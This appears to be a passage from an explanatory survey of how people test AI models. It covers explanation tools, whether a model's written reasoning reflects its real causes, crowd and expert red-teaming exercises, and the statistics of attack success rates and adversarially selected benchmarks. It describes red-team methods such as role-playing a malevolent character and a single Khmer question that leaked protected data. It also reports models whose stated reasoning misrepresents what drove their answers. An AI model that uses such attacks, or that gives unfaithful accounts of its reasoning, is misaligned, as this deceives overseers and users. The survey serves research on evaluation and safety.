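For BERT, LIME didn't help in training or testing, and integrated gradients helped only in training. The student's weights alone may have helped in testing, but the result was just short of statistical significance. Participants who had also seen the word lists clearly did better at flipping test reviews, but not at predicting how BERT would classify them. They flipped 31.6% of the reviews, about two and a half times the rate of the group with no explanation.

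The lists probably helped because they gave participants words to add, whereas highlighting can only mark words that are already there. Participants couldn't see the lists during testing, but 18.2% of their insertions contained a listed word. Redwood's tools also suggested replacement words, and they made its contractors faster. The linear classifier's group never got a list, so that group's poor test results don't show that global explanations fail for simpler models.

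### Earlier experiments on prediction

Earlier studies had also found that explanations did little to help people predict a model's output. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) had 32 students predict a classifier's output before and after seeing one of five kinds of explanation. They balanced the examples to make the classifier wrong on half, so students couldn't predict its output just by working out the correct answer. On film reviews, students' accuracy was 62.7% before the explanations, which changed it by between −1.9 and +3.8 percentage points. None of the changes was statistically significant, but the margins of error were around ten points, so the study could have missed a moderate benefit.

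Two methods did better in other settings. LIME raised students' accuracy by 11.3 points on records used to predict people's income. Showing students a similar example from the training data raised their accuracy by 9.5 points when they predicted the effect of an edit. The students' ratings of the explanations didn't predict which ones would help them, so testers' high ratings of a tool are poor evidence that it works.

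One of Hase and Bansal's examples shows why an explanation may not help with editing. The classifier had labelled a review of "a bittersweet film" positive, and a method called Anchor gave "bittersweet" as a sufficient reason. An edit changed several words, including "bittersweet" to "teary", and the label became negative. A tester wants to know what happens when "bittersweet" is removed, and can't work that out from knowing that the word was enough for a positive label.

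Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018), in *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, compared explanations with simply showing people the model's answers. They asked 280 online workers to predict how a model would answer questions about pictures. Heat maps of the parts of the picture that mattered and the model's confidence scores made no significant difference. But seeing the model's actual answers to 50 training examples raised workers' accuracy at predicting its exact answer from 21.3% to 51.1%. They learned, for instance, that it usually answered "no" when asked if it was raining. Such habits were unusually easy to spot because each worker saw the same question with 100 pictures. Still, testers who edit inputs already see the model's answers, so an explanation has to add something to them to be useful.

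### Following the highlights

An explanation can also replace a tester's bias with its own. In the hotel experiment, participants made more than 40% of their edits to the most strongly highlighted fifth of the words. The order in which the film-review workers changed words suggests that they had paid much less attention to highlighting.

This preference can make even useless highlighting look useful. Participants who make 42% of their edits on highlighted words would still find about 42% of their flips there, compared with only 20% if they had spread their edits evenly. Someone who sees only the successful edits could easily conclude that the highlighting had identified the model's weak points.

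Arora and colleagues found that edits to highlighted words were more effective than other edits, by an amount that varied with the explanation method. LIME's highlights were the least useful, yet 67.2% of participants' first substitutions fell on them, the highest share for any method. The LIME group also flipped the fewest test reviews. This is consistent with a poor explanation displacing better guesses, but the gap between this group and the one with no explanation could be due to chance, and participants might have edited some of the highlighted words anyway.

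Even a good explanation will skew what testers look for. The student model scored words individually, so it couldn't represent effects that depend on combinations of words, such as negation. It disagreed with BERT on about one review in eight, and such effects may explain some of those disagreements. Testers who rely on the student model's word lists may never look for them.

### Reading a model's stated reasoning

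Many current models write out their reasoning before answering, and people can read it without access to the model's internals. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) surveyed nine experienced users, and eight said they review such reasoning sometimes or often. To a tester, the written reasoning looks like a direct explanation of why the model did what it did.

Seeing inside the model can make people more confident without making them much more accurate. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, showed 28 people GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question and asked them to predict its answer to an altered version. GPT-4's explanations raised their accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%, or 14 more correct predictions out of 700. Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some explanations misled people by drawing attention to a plausible detail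 that did not matter.

Language models seem to benefit more from such explanations. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had five models predict the answers of 18 others, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, with and without their explanations. They measured the share of prediction errors that the explanations removed:

$$G = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}},$$

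where $A$ is the predictors' accuracy. $G$ ranged from 11% to 37%. By the same formula, the people in Hong and Roth's experiment gained about 5%, though the questions and models were different. Model predictors may also be poor substitutes for people. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found that they seem to rely mainly on their own knowledge of the task, with explanations changing few of their predictions.

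Between 5% and 15% of the explanations that Mayne and colleagues examined led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men. A tester who took the explanation at face value would have predicted that it would not swerve. Testing the explanation would have exposed the inconsistency with a single edit.

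People also struggle to tell which parts of a model's reasoning affect later parts. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, removed sentences from models' reasoning one at a time to see which removals changed a later sentence. They then asked 80 people to pick the influential sentence from four options. People were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. In one problem about a runner, a later sentence repeated that each sprint was 60 metres. Removing the earlier sentence that gave this distance didn't change the later one, but removing "Hmm, let me break this down step by step" did. The problems were all simple school mathematics, and the study tested whether people could find links between sentences, not whether they could find failures. But a tester who misreads those links may edit the wrong part of the input.

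A model's written reasoning can also have little to do with its answer. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), researchers added a cue to the prompt that pointed to a particular answer. The model gave that answer 95% of the time, compared with 37% without the cue, and usually none of its written steps substantially affected the answer. But *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) reports that hints inserted into three models' reasoning reliably changed their answers.

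Better displays solve only part of this problem. A user study in *ReTrace* (Felder, 2025) found that people understood a model's reasoning more accurately from interactive diagrams than from raw text. But a clear diagram of the steps may not show which of them affected the answer, and it can't show what the model left out. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people found omissions the hardest reasoning errors to detect.

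### Tools that read a model's internal activity

Newer tools translate a model's internal activity into words, which might reveal influences that the model's written reasoning omits. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested three of these tools on ordinary mistakes and oddities. In one case, the model Gemma 3 misdescribed the range of numbers that a short program would produce. It made the error in 26 of 30 responses when the program's two settings were named "max" and "min", but in one of 30 when they were named "a" and "b".

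An AI agent had to predict whether edits like this would change the model's behaviour. It predicted no better with any of the tools than by reading the conversation alone. The tools' output usually mentioned both the thing being edited and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. The causal link was explicit in one tool's output for only 0.6% of the edits that did change behaviour. The same kinds of tools have helped agents audit models in which researchers had implanted a hidden behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that an implanted behaviour is easier to spot because it shows up as a concept that is absent from the prompt.

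These predictors were AI agents, and people might use the tools differently. Human testers who can query the model also need predictions less, because they can try the edit themselves. A tool would be most useful to them for suggesting edits they wouldn't have thought of. Karvonen and colleagues doubt that current tools help much with this either. They took four published cases in which a tool had revealed the cause of a strange behaviour, and gave two older Claude models only a description of the behaviour. In every case, each model named the cause within its first three guesses in at least six of ten attempts. But the models were given a failure that someone had already noticed, whereas a tester has to find one first.

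## Human testing of chat models: who tests and what they try

Testing a chat model also requires deciding what counts as a failure. A request for advice has many good answers and many bad ones, so nobody can fix the right answer in advance, as they can when a model labels a film review positive or negative. Validators therefore read the conversation and judge whether the model's output is bad, rather than checking that an edited text still has the answer the tester claims. A failure is valid if enough validators agree that the output is bad.

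A chat model's tester holds a conversation instead of editing one text, and chooses each message after reading the last reply. Most chat models generate their replies partly at random, so the same message may get a refusal the first time and a harmful answer the second.

### Anthropic's crowd of testers

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes one of the first large tests of this kind. Anthropic recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States, nearly all through Mechanical Turk. The researchers asked them to make an AI assistant "behave badly" and gave them a short list of example topics, but deliberately left "harmful" undefined.

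Before each attack, the tester wrote a short description of the plan, then had a conversation of about four turns with the model. At every turn the screen showed two replies, and the tester picked the more harmful one. Showing two replies made a harmful one more likely to appear. If each reply has an independent 10% chance of being harmful, at least one will be harmful 19% of the time. At the end, testers rated their own success from 0 to 4. Mechanical Turk workers earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for a set of five conversations, and could finish at least two sets an hour.

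Testers attacked four types of model, each in three sizes (2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters), without knowing which one they had. The simplest was a plain language model with one example conversation to imitate. Another had 14 examples of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. The rejection-sampling models generated 16 replies and kept the two a separate scoring model rated least harmful. Anthropic trained the last type with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to produce replies the scoring model rated highly.

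The crowd made 38,961 attacks and considered about 35% of them successful. By the testers' own ratings, model size made no clear difference, and the rejection-sampling models were the hardest to attack, apparently because they gave evasive replies. By the scoring model's ratings, RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew. But Anthropic had trained those models to earn high scores of this kind, so they could score well without people finding them less harmful.

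### How far people agree about harm

To find out whether other people shared the testers' judgements, Ganguli and colleagues had three validators review each of 1,000 conversations. They measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{P - P_e}{1 - P_e},$$

where $P$ is the share of pairs of ratings that agree and $P_e$ is the share that would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. For the tester and the three validators together, it was 0.32 on the five-point scale and 0.49 when the researchers reduced the scale to success or failure. For the validators alone, it reached 0.55.

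If 35% of attacks succeed, two people who each labeled 35% of attacks as successful at random would agree $0.35^2 + 0.65^2 = 54.5\%$ of the time. A kappa of 0.49 then means that about 77% of pairs agreed on whether an attack had worked, and almost one pair in four disagreed.

Researchers still differ on what counts as a successful attack. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 papers on red teaming and found that 23 didn't define harmfulness. They then ran eight automatic judges from those papers on the same 1,040 replies from two older Llama models under an automated attack. The attack success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the judge and the model. Llama 2 looked more vulnerable under one judge and Llama 3 under another, but one researcher's hand labels showed little difference between the models.

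All eight judges agreed on 928 of the replies, and for 918 of those they agreed that the attack had failed. The researcher found 48 successful attacks by hand, and the judges disagreed on 39 of them. The disagreement was therefore concentrated on the replies that matter most, those where the attack succeeded.

Judges disagree about whether an attack succeeded partly because "success" can mean that the model did what the tester asked or that the output could hurt someone. One Llama model answered a request for fake news with a story about pirates too absurd for any reader to believe. Some judges flagged it, while others treated it as parody.

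Even with a written rule, a validator needs enough knowledge to apply it. Wan and colleagues note that someone who can program can tell whether a piece of code would work, but may accept an invented claim about the history of an unfamiliar country. Ganguli and colleagues had the same worry about replies on weapons and drugs, because they didn't know whether their crowdworkers understood the chemistry. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that people's harm ratings for requests with the same meaning could differ by 100 points depending on the wording. Validators may therefore count fluent but useless instructions as a model failure and miss instructions that are dull but workable.

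### What the crowd never tried

About 50 people made about 80% of the attacks on Anthropic's models, averaging roughly 620 each, compared with about 28 for everyone else. Some workers reused a template, asking for an insult for one group after another, and the payment per set rewarded this. Ganguli and colleagues reanalysed the data to allow for the most prolific and the most skilled testers, and their main comparisons between models still held, though the reanalysis could not account for attacks that nobody tried.

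The researchers saw no attacks on code generation, although they had trained the models partly on code. They also attacked the models informally and found that asking an RLHF model to play a malevolent character worked. The crowd's data contained no attacks of this type.

We can learn very little about the models from these gaps. With few or no attempts involving code, the data can't show how often a model would write harmful code. Anthropic kept unsuccessful attacks as well as successful ones, so any failed attempts involving code would be in the data. The staff's attack worked, so the model's resistance can't explain why the crowd never reported it.

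The gaps are evidence about the testers. Suppose each tester has an independent chance $c$ of trying a certain type of attack at least once. The probability that none of the 324 testers tries it is $(1-c)^{324}$, which falls below 5% once $c$ exceeds about 0.9%. So if nobody tried it, probably fewer than one in a hundred such workers would try it under the same instructions.

The instructions may explain much of this. Testers who are told to get "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things" out of an assistant will probably think of speech before software. Ganguli and colleagues considered mentioning code in the instructions but left it out to encourage creativity. In a sample that validators labelled, the most common types of attack were discrimination, hate speech, violence, non-violent wrongdoing such as lying or cheating, and bullying. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*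 (2026) uses simulated testers to study the effect of such wording.

### How practitioners describe their reasoning

Paid crowdworkers may have little reason to think hard about how a model works, but enthusiasts do. For *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023), Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people who were attacking language models in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT's release. They included research scientists, security testers, an artist and an inventory worker at a cannabis farm. Most attacked models in their own time, out of curiosity or for fun.

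The testers interviewed most often described the model as a fortress, with walls to get around and guards to bypass. Others described it as an object they could push in some direction or back into a corner. Someone who imagines a wall may look for a single gap, while someone who imagines pushing may expect gradual progress over many messages. The interviews can't show whether the metaphors changed what people tried or only how they described it afterwards.

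Some participants avoided theories altogether. One compared the work to alchemy, in which people mix things without knowing why they react, and thought this attitude kept testers honest about how little they understood. Such testers are less likely to be misled by a wrong mental model. But they can't use one success to predict where they'll find another, so they have to rely on trial and error and on what has worked for others.

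Participants relied heavily on ideas from other people's posts and group chats. One estimated that at most a dozen people on Twitter were really active, and even members of professional teams collected techniques there. The participants' attacks therefore probably overlapped. But testers may be less close-knit than the study suggests, because Inie and colleagues began with the most active posters and asked each interviewee to recommend others.

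Most participants also kept no organised record of their prompts or the model's replies, though several thought they should. Without one, they couldn't work out success rates for different types of attack.

Later interviews suggest that testers' training also shapes how they search for failures. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who had built or used public collections of attacks for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*. All had a background in computer science. Twenty described red teaming as a search through an enormous space of prompts, and two as detecting inappropriate content. Nineteen worked only with single messages, which can't reveal failures that emerge later in a conversation. Most were doctoral students and only three worked in industry, so companies' teams may work differently.

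### Telling testers where to look

If testers left to themselves probe the same areas, an organiser can assign them different ones. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues tried this at Google DeepMind in January 2024, with 225 testers and 8,360 conversations (*STAR*, 2024). A program wrote each tester's instructions by filling in a template. The instructions specified which rule of a safety policy to try to make the model break, how aggressive to be, and what kind of use to imitate, such as looking up information. For hate speech and stereotypes, they also named a target group, defined by race, gender or both. Testers chose their own topic within these limits.

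Weidinger and colleagues compared the results with Anthropic's attacks, attacks from a public exercise at the hacker conference DEF CON, and real conversations that users had flagged because a model behaved in a way they didn't want. They took 3,000 to 4,000 conversations from each source, sorted them into 20 clusters by text similarity, and named the clusters by hand. The table shows the share of each source's conversations that fell into each of five clusters.

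| Topic | Flagged by real users | Anthropic | DEF CON | STAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice and recommendations | 30.1% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 1.3% |
| Image analysis and software | 13.5% | under 0.1% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Requests for help with malicious acts | 0.4% | 21.2% | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| Passwords and account security | 2.6% | 0.2% | 12.3% | 0.3% |
| Gender and race bias, women | 2.1% | 3.7% | 1.2% | 25.5% |

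STAR's testers focused on the areas their instructions specified. They didn't cover a wider range overall, and Weidinger and colleagues claim only better control over the target area. Only one of the 3,767 conversations from Anthropic fell into the software cluster, which supports the impression that Anthropic's testers had ignored code.

The first two topics account for 44% of the conversations that users flagged, but no more than 1.3% of the conversations in any of the three testing projects. The 44% is not an estimate of the harm that testers missed, because users also flag replies that are merely unhelpful, the models were different, and STAR's testers couldn't upload documents as real users might. Still, testers rarely tried ordinary requests for advice and help with software, which evidently go wrong often enough to annoy people.

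STAR also tested whether matching people to the group under attack helps. Validators who belonged to the group judged that the model had broken the hate-speech rule in 50% of conversations, compared with 41% for other validators. For stereotypes the figures were 44% and 41%, a gap that could be due to chance. Members of the group were more likely to object to indirect references and flattering stereotypes, while other validators were more likely to object when the model let a user's offensive remark go unchallenged.

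Half of the attacks on each group were supposed to come from its own members. Members succeeded about as often as outsiders, with no significant difference. So membership affected what people recognised as harm, but not how often they could produce it. Members and outsiders could still have found different failures, which a success rate wouldn't show.

Two validators rated each conversation and wrote down their reasons. If their ratings were at least two steps apart on a four-point scale, a third validator read both sets of reasons and gave another rating. Agreement was still only moderate, at 0.50 on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance. People disagreed about whether a fictional story could break a rule, and whether the model was to blame when a tester had tricked it. More careful reading wouldn't necessarily settle these disputes, because they are about what the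 rule should be.

### Language and background

According to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), most red teamers employed by companies have limited knowledge of linguistics, culture, history, law or ethics, and most testing is in English. Technical knowledge seems helpful for some attacks but not essential. Inie and colleagues cite a 92-person experiment in which people without special training could get around a model's safeguards, though those who rated their own knowledge of such attacks more highly tended to succeed more often.

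Knowledge of a culture can matter more when testers are looking for stereotypes. The *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) describes an exercise that Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) ran with 54 specialists from nine Asian countries, in fields such as linguistics and sociology. Before testing, the participants chose the kinds of bias that mattered most in their own countries. The Indian group asked for caste, which is not on a standard American list of biases. Age is on that list, and the Vietnamese group wanted to test for prejudice against the young because their society respects age.

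Outsiders would have struggled to recognise some of the failures. In a dialogue between three Singaporean prisoners, a model gave the gambler a Chinese name, the drunkard an Indian one and the drug user a Malay one, matching local stereotypes. In another case, a Thai tester gave a false and insulting explanation of an idiom, and the model repeated it instead of correcting it.

Validators accepted 67.2% of the replies that testers flagged in regional languages and 49.2% of those in English. IMDA takes this as a sign of weaker safeguards in the regional languages, but warns that testers' language skills affected the result. Because the percentages cover only flagged replies, they measure how often validators agreed with testers, not how often the model failed. The gap may also reflect different scoring standards, since IMDA's staff scored the English entries and people appointed for each country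 scored the rest. Testers may have been better at spotting real bias in their own language, too.

The scoring rules influenced the findings too. Testers needed only one message for 86.1% of their successes, but they earned three points for succeeding with one message and one point for succeeding with three.

For its next exercise, IMDA brought together more than 80 people from 14 countries to make applications leak protected data. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) reports that one participant needed 58 techniques and more than an hour to get the data in English, but only one simple question in Khmer. This is only one case, but a team working only in English would have missed the weakness in Khmer.

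Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, looked more closely at how testers turn personal experience into attacks. They recruited 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside Seoul, whom employers and others often look down on, and gave each 45 minutes with a chat model. One participant, a private tutor, had heard that parents in one area wanted tutors only from prestigious universities, and built a scenario around such a parent. The participants made 82 attempts and judged 52 successful.

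It's hard to say how much the participants' experience contributed, because there was no comparison group and they judged their own work. The researchers also gave them a card of suggested strategies, which most kept open as they worked. The most common strategy, used in 37 of the 82 attempts, was to have the model play a prejudiced character. This resembles the attack that was missing from Anthropic's data, so a suggestion from the organisers (or three more years of public discussion) may be enough to fill such a gap. Participants also repeated what worked. One used role play in five of eight attacks, changing the character each time.

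People with the most relevant experience may also be harmed most by using it. Participants' distress rose sharply during the session, and afterwards they believed that others saw their group less favorably. The researchers recommended further support for five participants because of their reactions. Ganguli and colleagues, by contrast, found that their crowdworkers generally enjoyed the task, but those workers could choose their own topics and avoid anything that upset them.

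### Larger crowds

Public exercises recruit large numbers of people to make testing more varied. *Reality Check* (2025) argues that ordinary people can find failures that experts wouldn't anticipate, including ones tied to a language or culture. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes a late-2024 exercise open to any adult living in the United States. It enrolled 457 people, who tried to make a meal planner give dangerous advice, a travel assistant make mistakes and a film guide reveal spoilers. The organisers then picked testers for a second event from the 30 highest scorers. This is a sensible way to find skilled testers, but it may favour people with similar skills. To show that the public finds different failures from specialists, an exercise would have to give both groups the same models, time and rules.

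Gray Swan, a company that runs adversarial testing contests, held one of the largest with the UK AI Security Institute. It reports that in a month testers made 1.8 million attempts to elicit 44 specified kinds of harmful behaviour from 22 models, and that 62,000 (about 3.4%) succeeded (Gray Swan, 2025). An even spread would be about 1,900 attempts per behaviour on each model. This is far more thorough than Anthropic's crowd could be in 2022, but only for the behaviours on the list. More testers would make more attempts at those 44 but would have no reason to look for others.

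## What the failures found say about the model, and what finding none says

A valid failure in an adversarial test directly supports only the claim that the model can fail in that way. Reports often mix this claim with two others: that the model fails this often in use, and that it is worse than another model. Judging either of those requires knowing how the testers chose what to try. For example, testers in Gray Swan's contest succeeded in about 3.4% of their attempts, but that doesn't mean that 3.4% of ordinary conversations with those models turn harmful, or that a model with a lower rate would be safer to use.

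### What one failure establishes

A single valid failure proves that the model can fail on that input, however many times it succeeds afterward. For some purposes, one failure is enough. If a prompt gets a model to explain how to make a weapon, it hardly matters how rarely ordinary users would type it, because anyone who wants the explanation can copy the prompt.

The reason for the failure is harder to establish. When the quiz model named Martin Luther King Jr. instead of Abraham Lincoln, it may have been unable to reason in several steps, or the title "I Have a Dream" may simply have prompted King's name. Asking about the buildings where less famous speeches took place would help distinguish these explanations.

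One failure also doesn't show that the model can't answer correctly. If a model answers a question correctly 70% of the time, about three in ten testers will see it fail on their first try. Testers can easily repeat the query to find out whether the model fails consistently or only some of the time.

### From failures to a failure rate

Sort everything people ask a model into kinds. Let $u_k$ be the share of use that belongs to kind $k$, and $r_k$ the model's failure rate on that kind as users write it. The failure rate in use is

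$$r = \sum_k u_k r_k.$$

The attack success rate has the same form, but with different numbers in both places:

$$s = \sum_k t_k a_k.$$

Here $t_k$ is the share of testers' attempts that went to kind $k$, and $a_k$ is the fraction of those attempts that succeeded. Testers choose kinds where they expect failures, so $t_k$ differs from $u_k$. Within each kind, they also write the hardest versions they can think of, so $a_k$ is usually higher than $r_k$.

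Suppose testers make 200 attempts on a classifier, with these results:

| Kind of input | Attempts | Valid failures | Success rate | Share of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 150 | 60 | 40% | 2% |
| Numbers | 50 | 5 | 10% | 8% |
| Everything else | 0 | none | unknown | 90% |

The attack success rate is 65 out of 200, or 32.5%. Weighting the failure rates for the two tested kinds by their share of use gives 0.02 × 0.40 + 0.08 × 0.10 = 1.6%. The other 90% of use is untested and could add 0 to 90 percentage points, so the failure rate in use could be as high as 91.6%. It could also be lower than 1.6%, because the 40% comes from sentences that testers designed to fool the classifier, which might handle nearly all ordinary negation correctly.

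Estimating a failure rate from the failures testers find requires assuming that someone knows what people use the model for, that testers tried every kind of input that matters, and that their attempts within each kind resemble what users write. The last assumption is the least plausible, because testers try not to write like ordinary users.

A classifier that rarely fails on ordinary text can still be easy to fool deliberately. Contractors could fool either the original or the retrained version of Redwood's injury classifier in under an hour on average, yet each version missed only two injuries in about 100,000 ordinary snippets. Two misses each are too few to show whether retraining changed the failure rate on ordinary text.

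### When testers find nothing

For random draws, a result of zero failures has a simple interpretation. Take $n$ conversations at random from a model's real use and have someone judge each one. If the true failure rate is $r$, the chance of seeing no failures is $(1-r)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample:

$$(1-r)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad r \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

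If a model produces no failures in 300 draws, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 1%, by what statisticians call the rule of three. A model that failed 1% of the time would produce no failures in a sample of 300 slightly less than 5% of the time.

With a bound of 1%, a model that has a million conversations a day could still fail in 10,000 of them. Lowering the bound to one in 100,000 would take 300,000 draws with no failures found. The bound also assumes that judges notice every failure. If they catch only a share $d$, the bound for $n$ draws rises to $3/(nd)$, so judges who miss half of the failures raise a 1% bound to 2%.

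Now suppose that testers make 300 attempts to break the model and none succeeds. The same formula can't bound the failure rate in use, because the attempts aren't random draws from use. Suppose, for example, that the model always gets one kind of question wrong, that this kind makes up 2% of use, and that no tester thinks of it. The failure rate in use is then at least 2%, twice the 1% bound the formula would give. Another 300,000 attempts by the same testers wouldn't reveal the problem, while 300 random draws from use would include at least one such question 99.8% of the time.

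The attempts may not be independent, either. If ten testers each try one idea thirty times, there are 300 attempts but only ten ideas. With $n = 10$, the same calculation leaves open the possibility that up to 26% of the ideas such people have would work.

The 1% bound does apply to use if we assume that testers' attempts are at least as likely to cause a failure as ordinary inputs are. That assumption can be wrong even though testers are trying to cause failures, because their beliefs about the model can lead them away from its weaknesses. In the comparison at Google DeepMind, for example, testers almost ignored two topics that users often flagged.

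When the concern is deliberate misuse, attackers matter more than ordinary users, and testers resemble attackers more closely. A bound calculated from the testers' results can still be misleading. In 569,000 attempts, testers in Anthropic's bounty programme found no universal jailbreak for the third version of its safeguards. By the rule of three, the chance of success per attempt would be below one in 190,000, yet experts outside the programme found one. The bound applied to the probable results of further attempts by similar testers, and these experts were a different kind. A report of no failures is therefore much more useful if it includes who tried, for how long, with what tools and at what targets.

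Random sampling can easily miss rare failures. To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 50,000 times, a researcher would have to check about 150,000 inputs. A tester who suspects the right weakness might find the same failure in an afternoon. Anyone who wants both a failure rate and a list of rare, serious failures needs both random sampling and adversarial testing.

### Which of two models is worse

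When a project ranks models on a test set made of the failures it collected, the ranking is unfair to the model that the testers were trying to fool. Suppose testers write 1,000 valid questions and keep the 200 that model A gets wrong:

| Model | Wrong answers on all 1,000 | Wrong answers on the 200 kept | Score on all 1,000 | Score on the 200 kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 200 | 80% | 0% |
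| B | 200 | 100 | 80% | 50% |
| C | 300 | 60 | 70% | 70% |

The testers threw out the questions that A answered correctly. On the questions they kept, B scores 50 points higher than A, although the two models are equally good overall. C is the worst of the three overall but scores highest on the kept questions, because its mistakes are unrelated to A's. It gets 30% of them wrong, the same as its overall rate, and most of its mistakes are on the questions the testers threw out.

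Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, warn that such test sets reward researchers for building models that are "different without being better". For instance, a developer could train a new model only on data the original target never saw, so that the two would make different mistakes. They also point out that the selection removes whatever the target model already does well, even skills essential to the task. A later model could lose one of those skills without scoring lower.

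Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured the effect with 18 models and four standard datasets. Their main experiment used an algorithm called AFLite instead of human testers. AFLite trained many small classifiers on one model's internal representation of each text and removed the items that most of the classifiers got right, leaving items that were hard for that model. Phang and colleagues repeated this with each of the 18 models as the target, then ran every model on every filtered set.

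Filtering with a stronger target model made the test harder for nearly all models. On one inference dataset, most models had scored between 80% and 90%, but none scored above 45% after the researchers filtered the data with the strongest model. Filtering also hurt the target more than the other models. Nearly every model fell several places in the ranking when it was the target, and none rose. The exceptions were the weakest models, which were already at the bottom.

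The rest of the ranking also changed with the choice of target, though Phang and colleagues acknowledge that much of this may be noise. On the inference sets filtered by the strongest models, all the scores fell between about 35% and 45%, so a few questions could move a model several places. Human judges also disagreed more about the right answers to the remaining questions, so comparisons between models depended heavily on the questions whose answers were most disputed.

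There is less evidence about tests that people write. Phang and colleagues trained their models on ordinary inference data and tested them on Adversarial NLI. In the second and third rounds, where the testers had been trying to fool RoBERTa, most models scored near chance, the largest did better, and RoBERTa scored clearly below chance. These were new copies of RoBERTa that had never seen the Adversarial NLI training data, so the disadvantage extended to close relatives of the testers' target. But only two of the models had served as targets for human testers, and stronger models still tended to do better overall. How unfair a test is to its target depends on how many weaknesses the models share. For example, quiz questions written against the retrieval system also fooled the neural models, but questions written against the neural models hardly fooled the retrieval system.

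Bowman and Dahl suggest that it is better to compare models by how hard it is to collect valid failures from each. Redwood did this when it timed how long contractors took to find failures in each of its two classifiers. Testers then aim their questions at each model separately. The comparison still assumes that the testers are equally skilled and motivated against both models, and equally wrong about both. If their favourite tricks happen to work better on one model, that model will look worse than it is.

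### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is the best-known recent test with this kind of selection. Before specialists could submit a question, Phan and colleagues' platform tried it on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, plus o1-mini and o1-preview if the question had no pictures. Every model had to get a short-answer question wrong, but one model could get a multiple-choice question right, since that might be luck.

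The platform logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions got past the panel, so the panel answered well enough to block the question in roughly four attempts out of five. On the 2,500 questions that also passed human review, the panel's four main models scored between 2.7% (GPT-4o) and 8.0% (o1). These scores aren't directly comparable with the block rate, because one good answer was usually enough to block a question and some attempts may have been revisions of earlier ones. Still, the scores alone don't show how many specialists' questions the same models could answer.

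Phan and colleagues say that the low scores are "partially by design". If the models always gave the same answers, the panel would have scored zero on every question with a written answer. It scored a little more because the models' answers varied between runs. Multiple-choice questions also raised the scores. They make up 24% of the questions and have at least five options each, so guessing on them could earn up to 4.8 points. Phan and colleagues warn against reading much into small changes in scores so close to zero.

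Models that weren't on the panel also scored low, so selection wasn't the only reason for the low scores. Grok 2 scored 3.0% and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking 6.6%. On the questions without pictures, DeepSeek-R1 scored 8.5% and o3-mini 13.4%, against 7.8% for o1. Even o3-mini's score is low, and part of its lead over o1 may come from the screening, which had removed the written-answer questions that o1 got right but not those that only o3-mini could answer.

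The screening also affects a second result, that models were badly overconfident. The models stated their confidence in each answer, and it typically exceeded their accuracy by more than 70 points. But a model that is 80% confident in each of 100 answers and gets exactly 80 right has accurate confidence. If a test keeps only the 20 questions it got wrong, the same model looks 80 points too confident. Screening can't explain the whole gap, because models outside the panel also had gaps of 73 to 87 points. The panel's gaps were somewhat larger, at 83 to 89 points, as one would expect if the screening had widened them.

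Scores have since risen quickly. Claude Fable 5 scored 53% in June 2026 in tests by the company Artificial Analysis, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much*. Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, scored 74.2% with tools, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Phan and colleagues had thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of 2025.

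Some of the rise from 8.0% to 74.2% comes from differences in the test conditions. The early models had no tools, and o1 was on the panel while the new models weren't. Early 2025 scores from other models that weren't on the panel suggest that this raised scores by only a few points. Phan and colleagues had removed questions that a simple web search could answer, but tools can still help with calculations and longer research. These differences are far too small to explain a 66-point gain, so most of it must reflect better models.

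Comparisons among the newer models avoid the most obvious unfairness, because none of them was used to choose the questions. Anthropic lists scores with tools of 67.7% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 57.2% for GPT-6 Astra. Four of the six models on the panel were OpenAI's, so the exam could be slightly harder for OpenAI's newer models if weaknesses persist within a model family, though the effect is probably small after so many generations.

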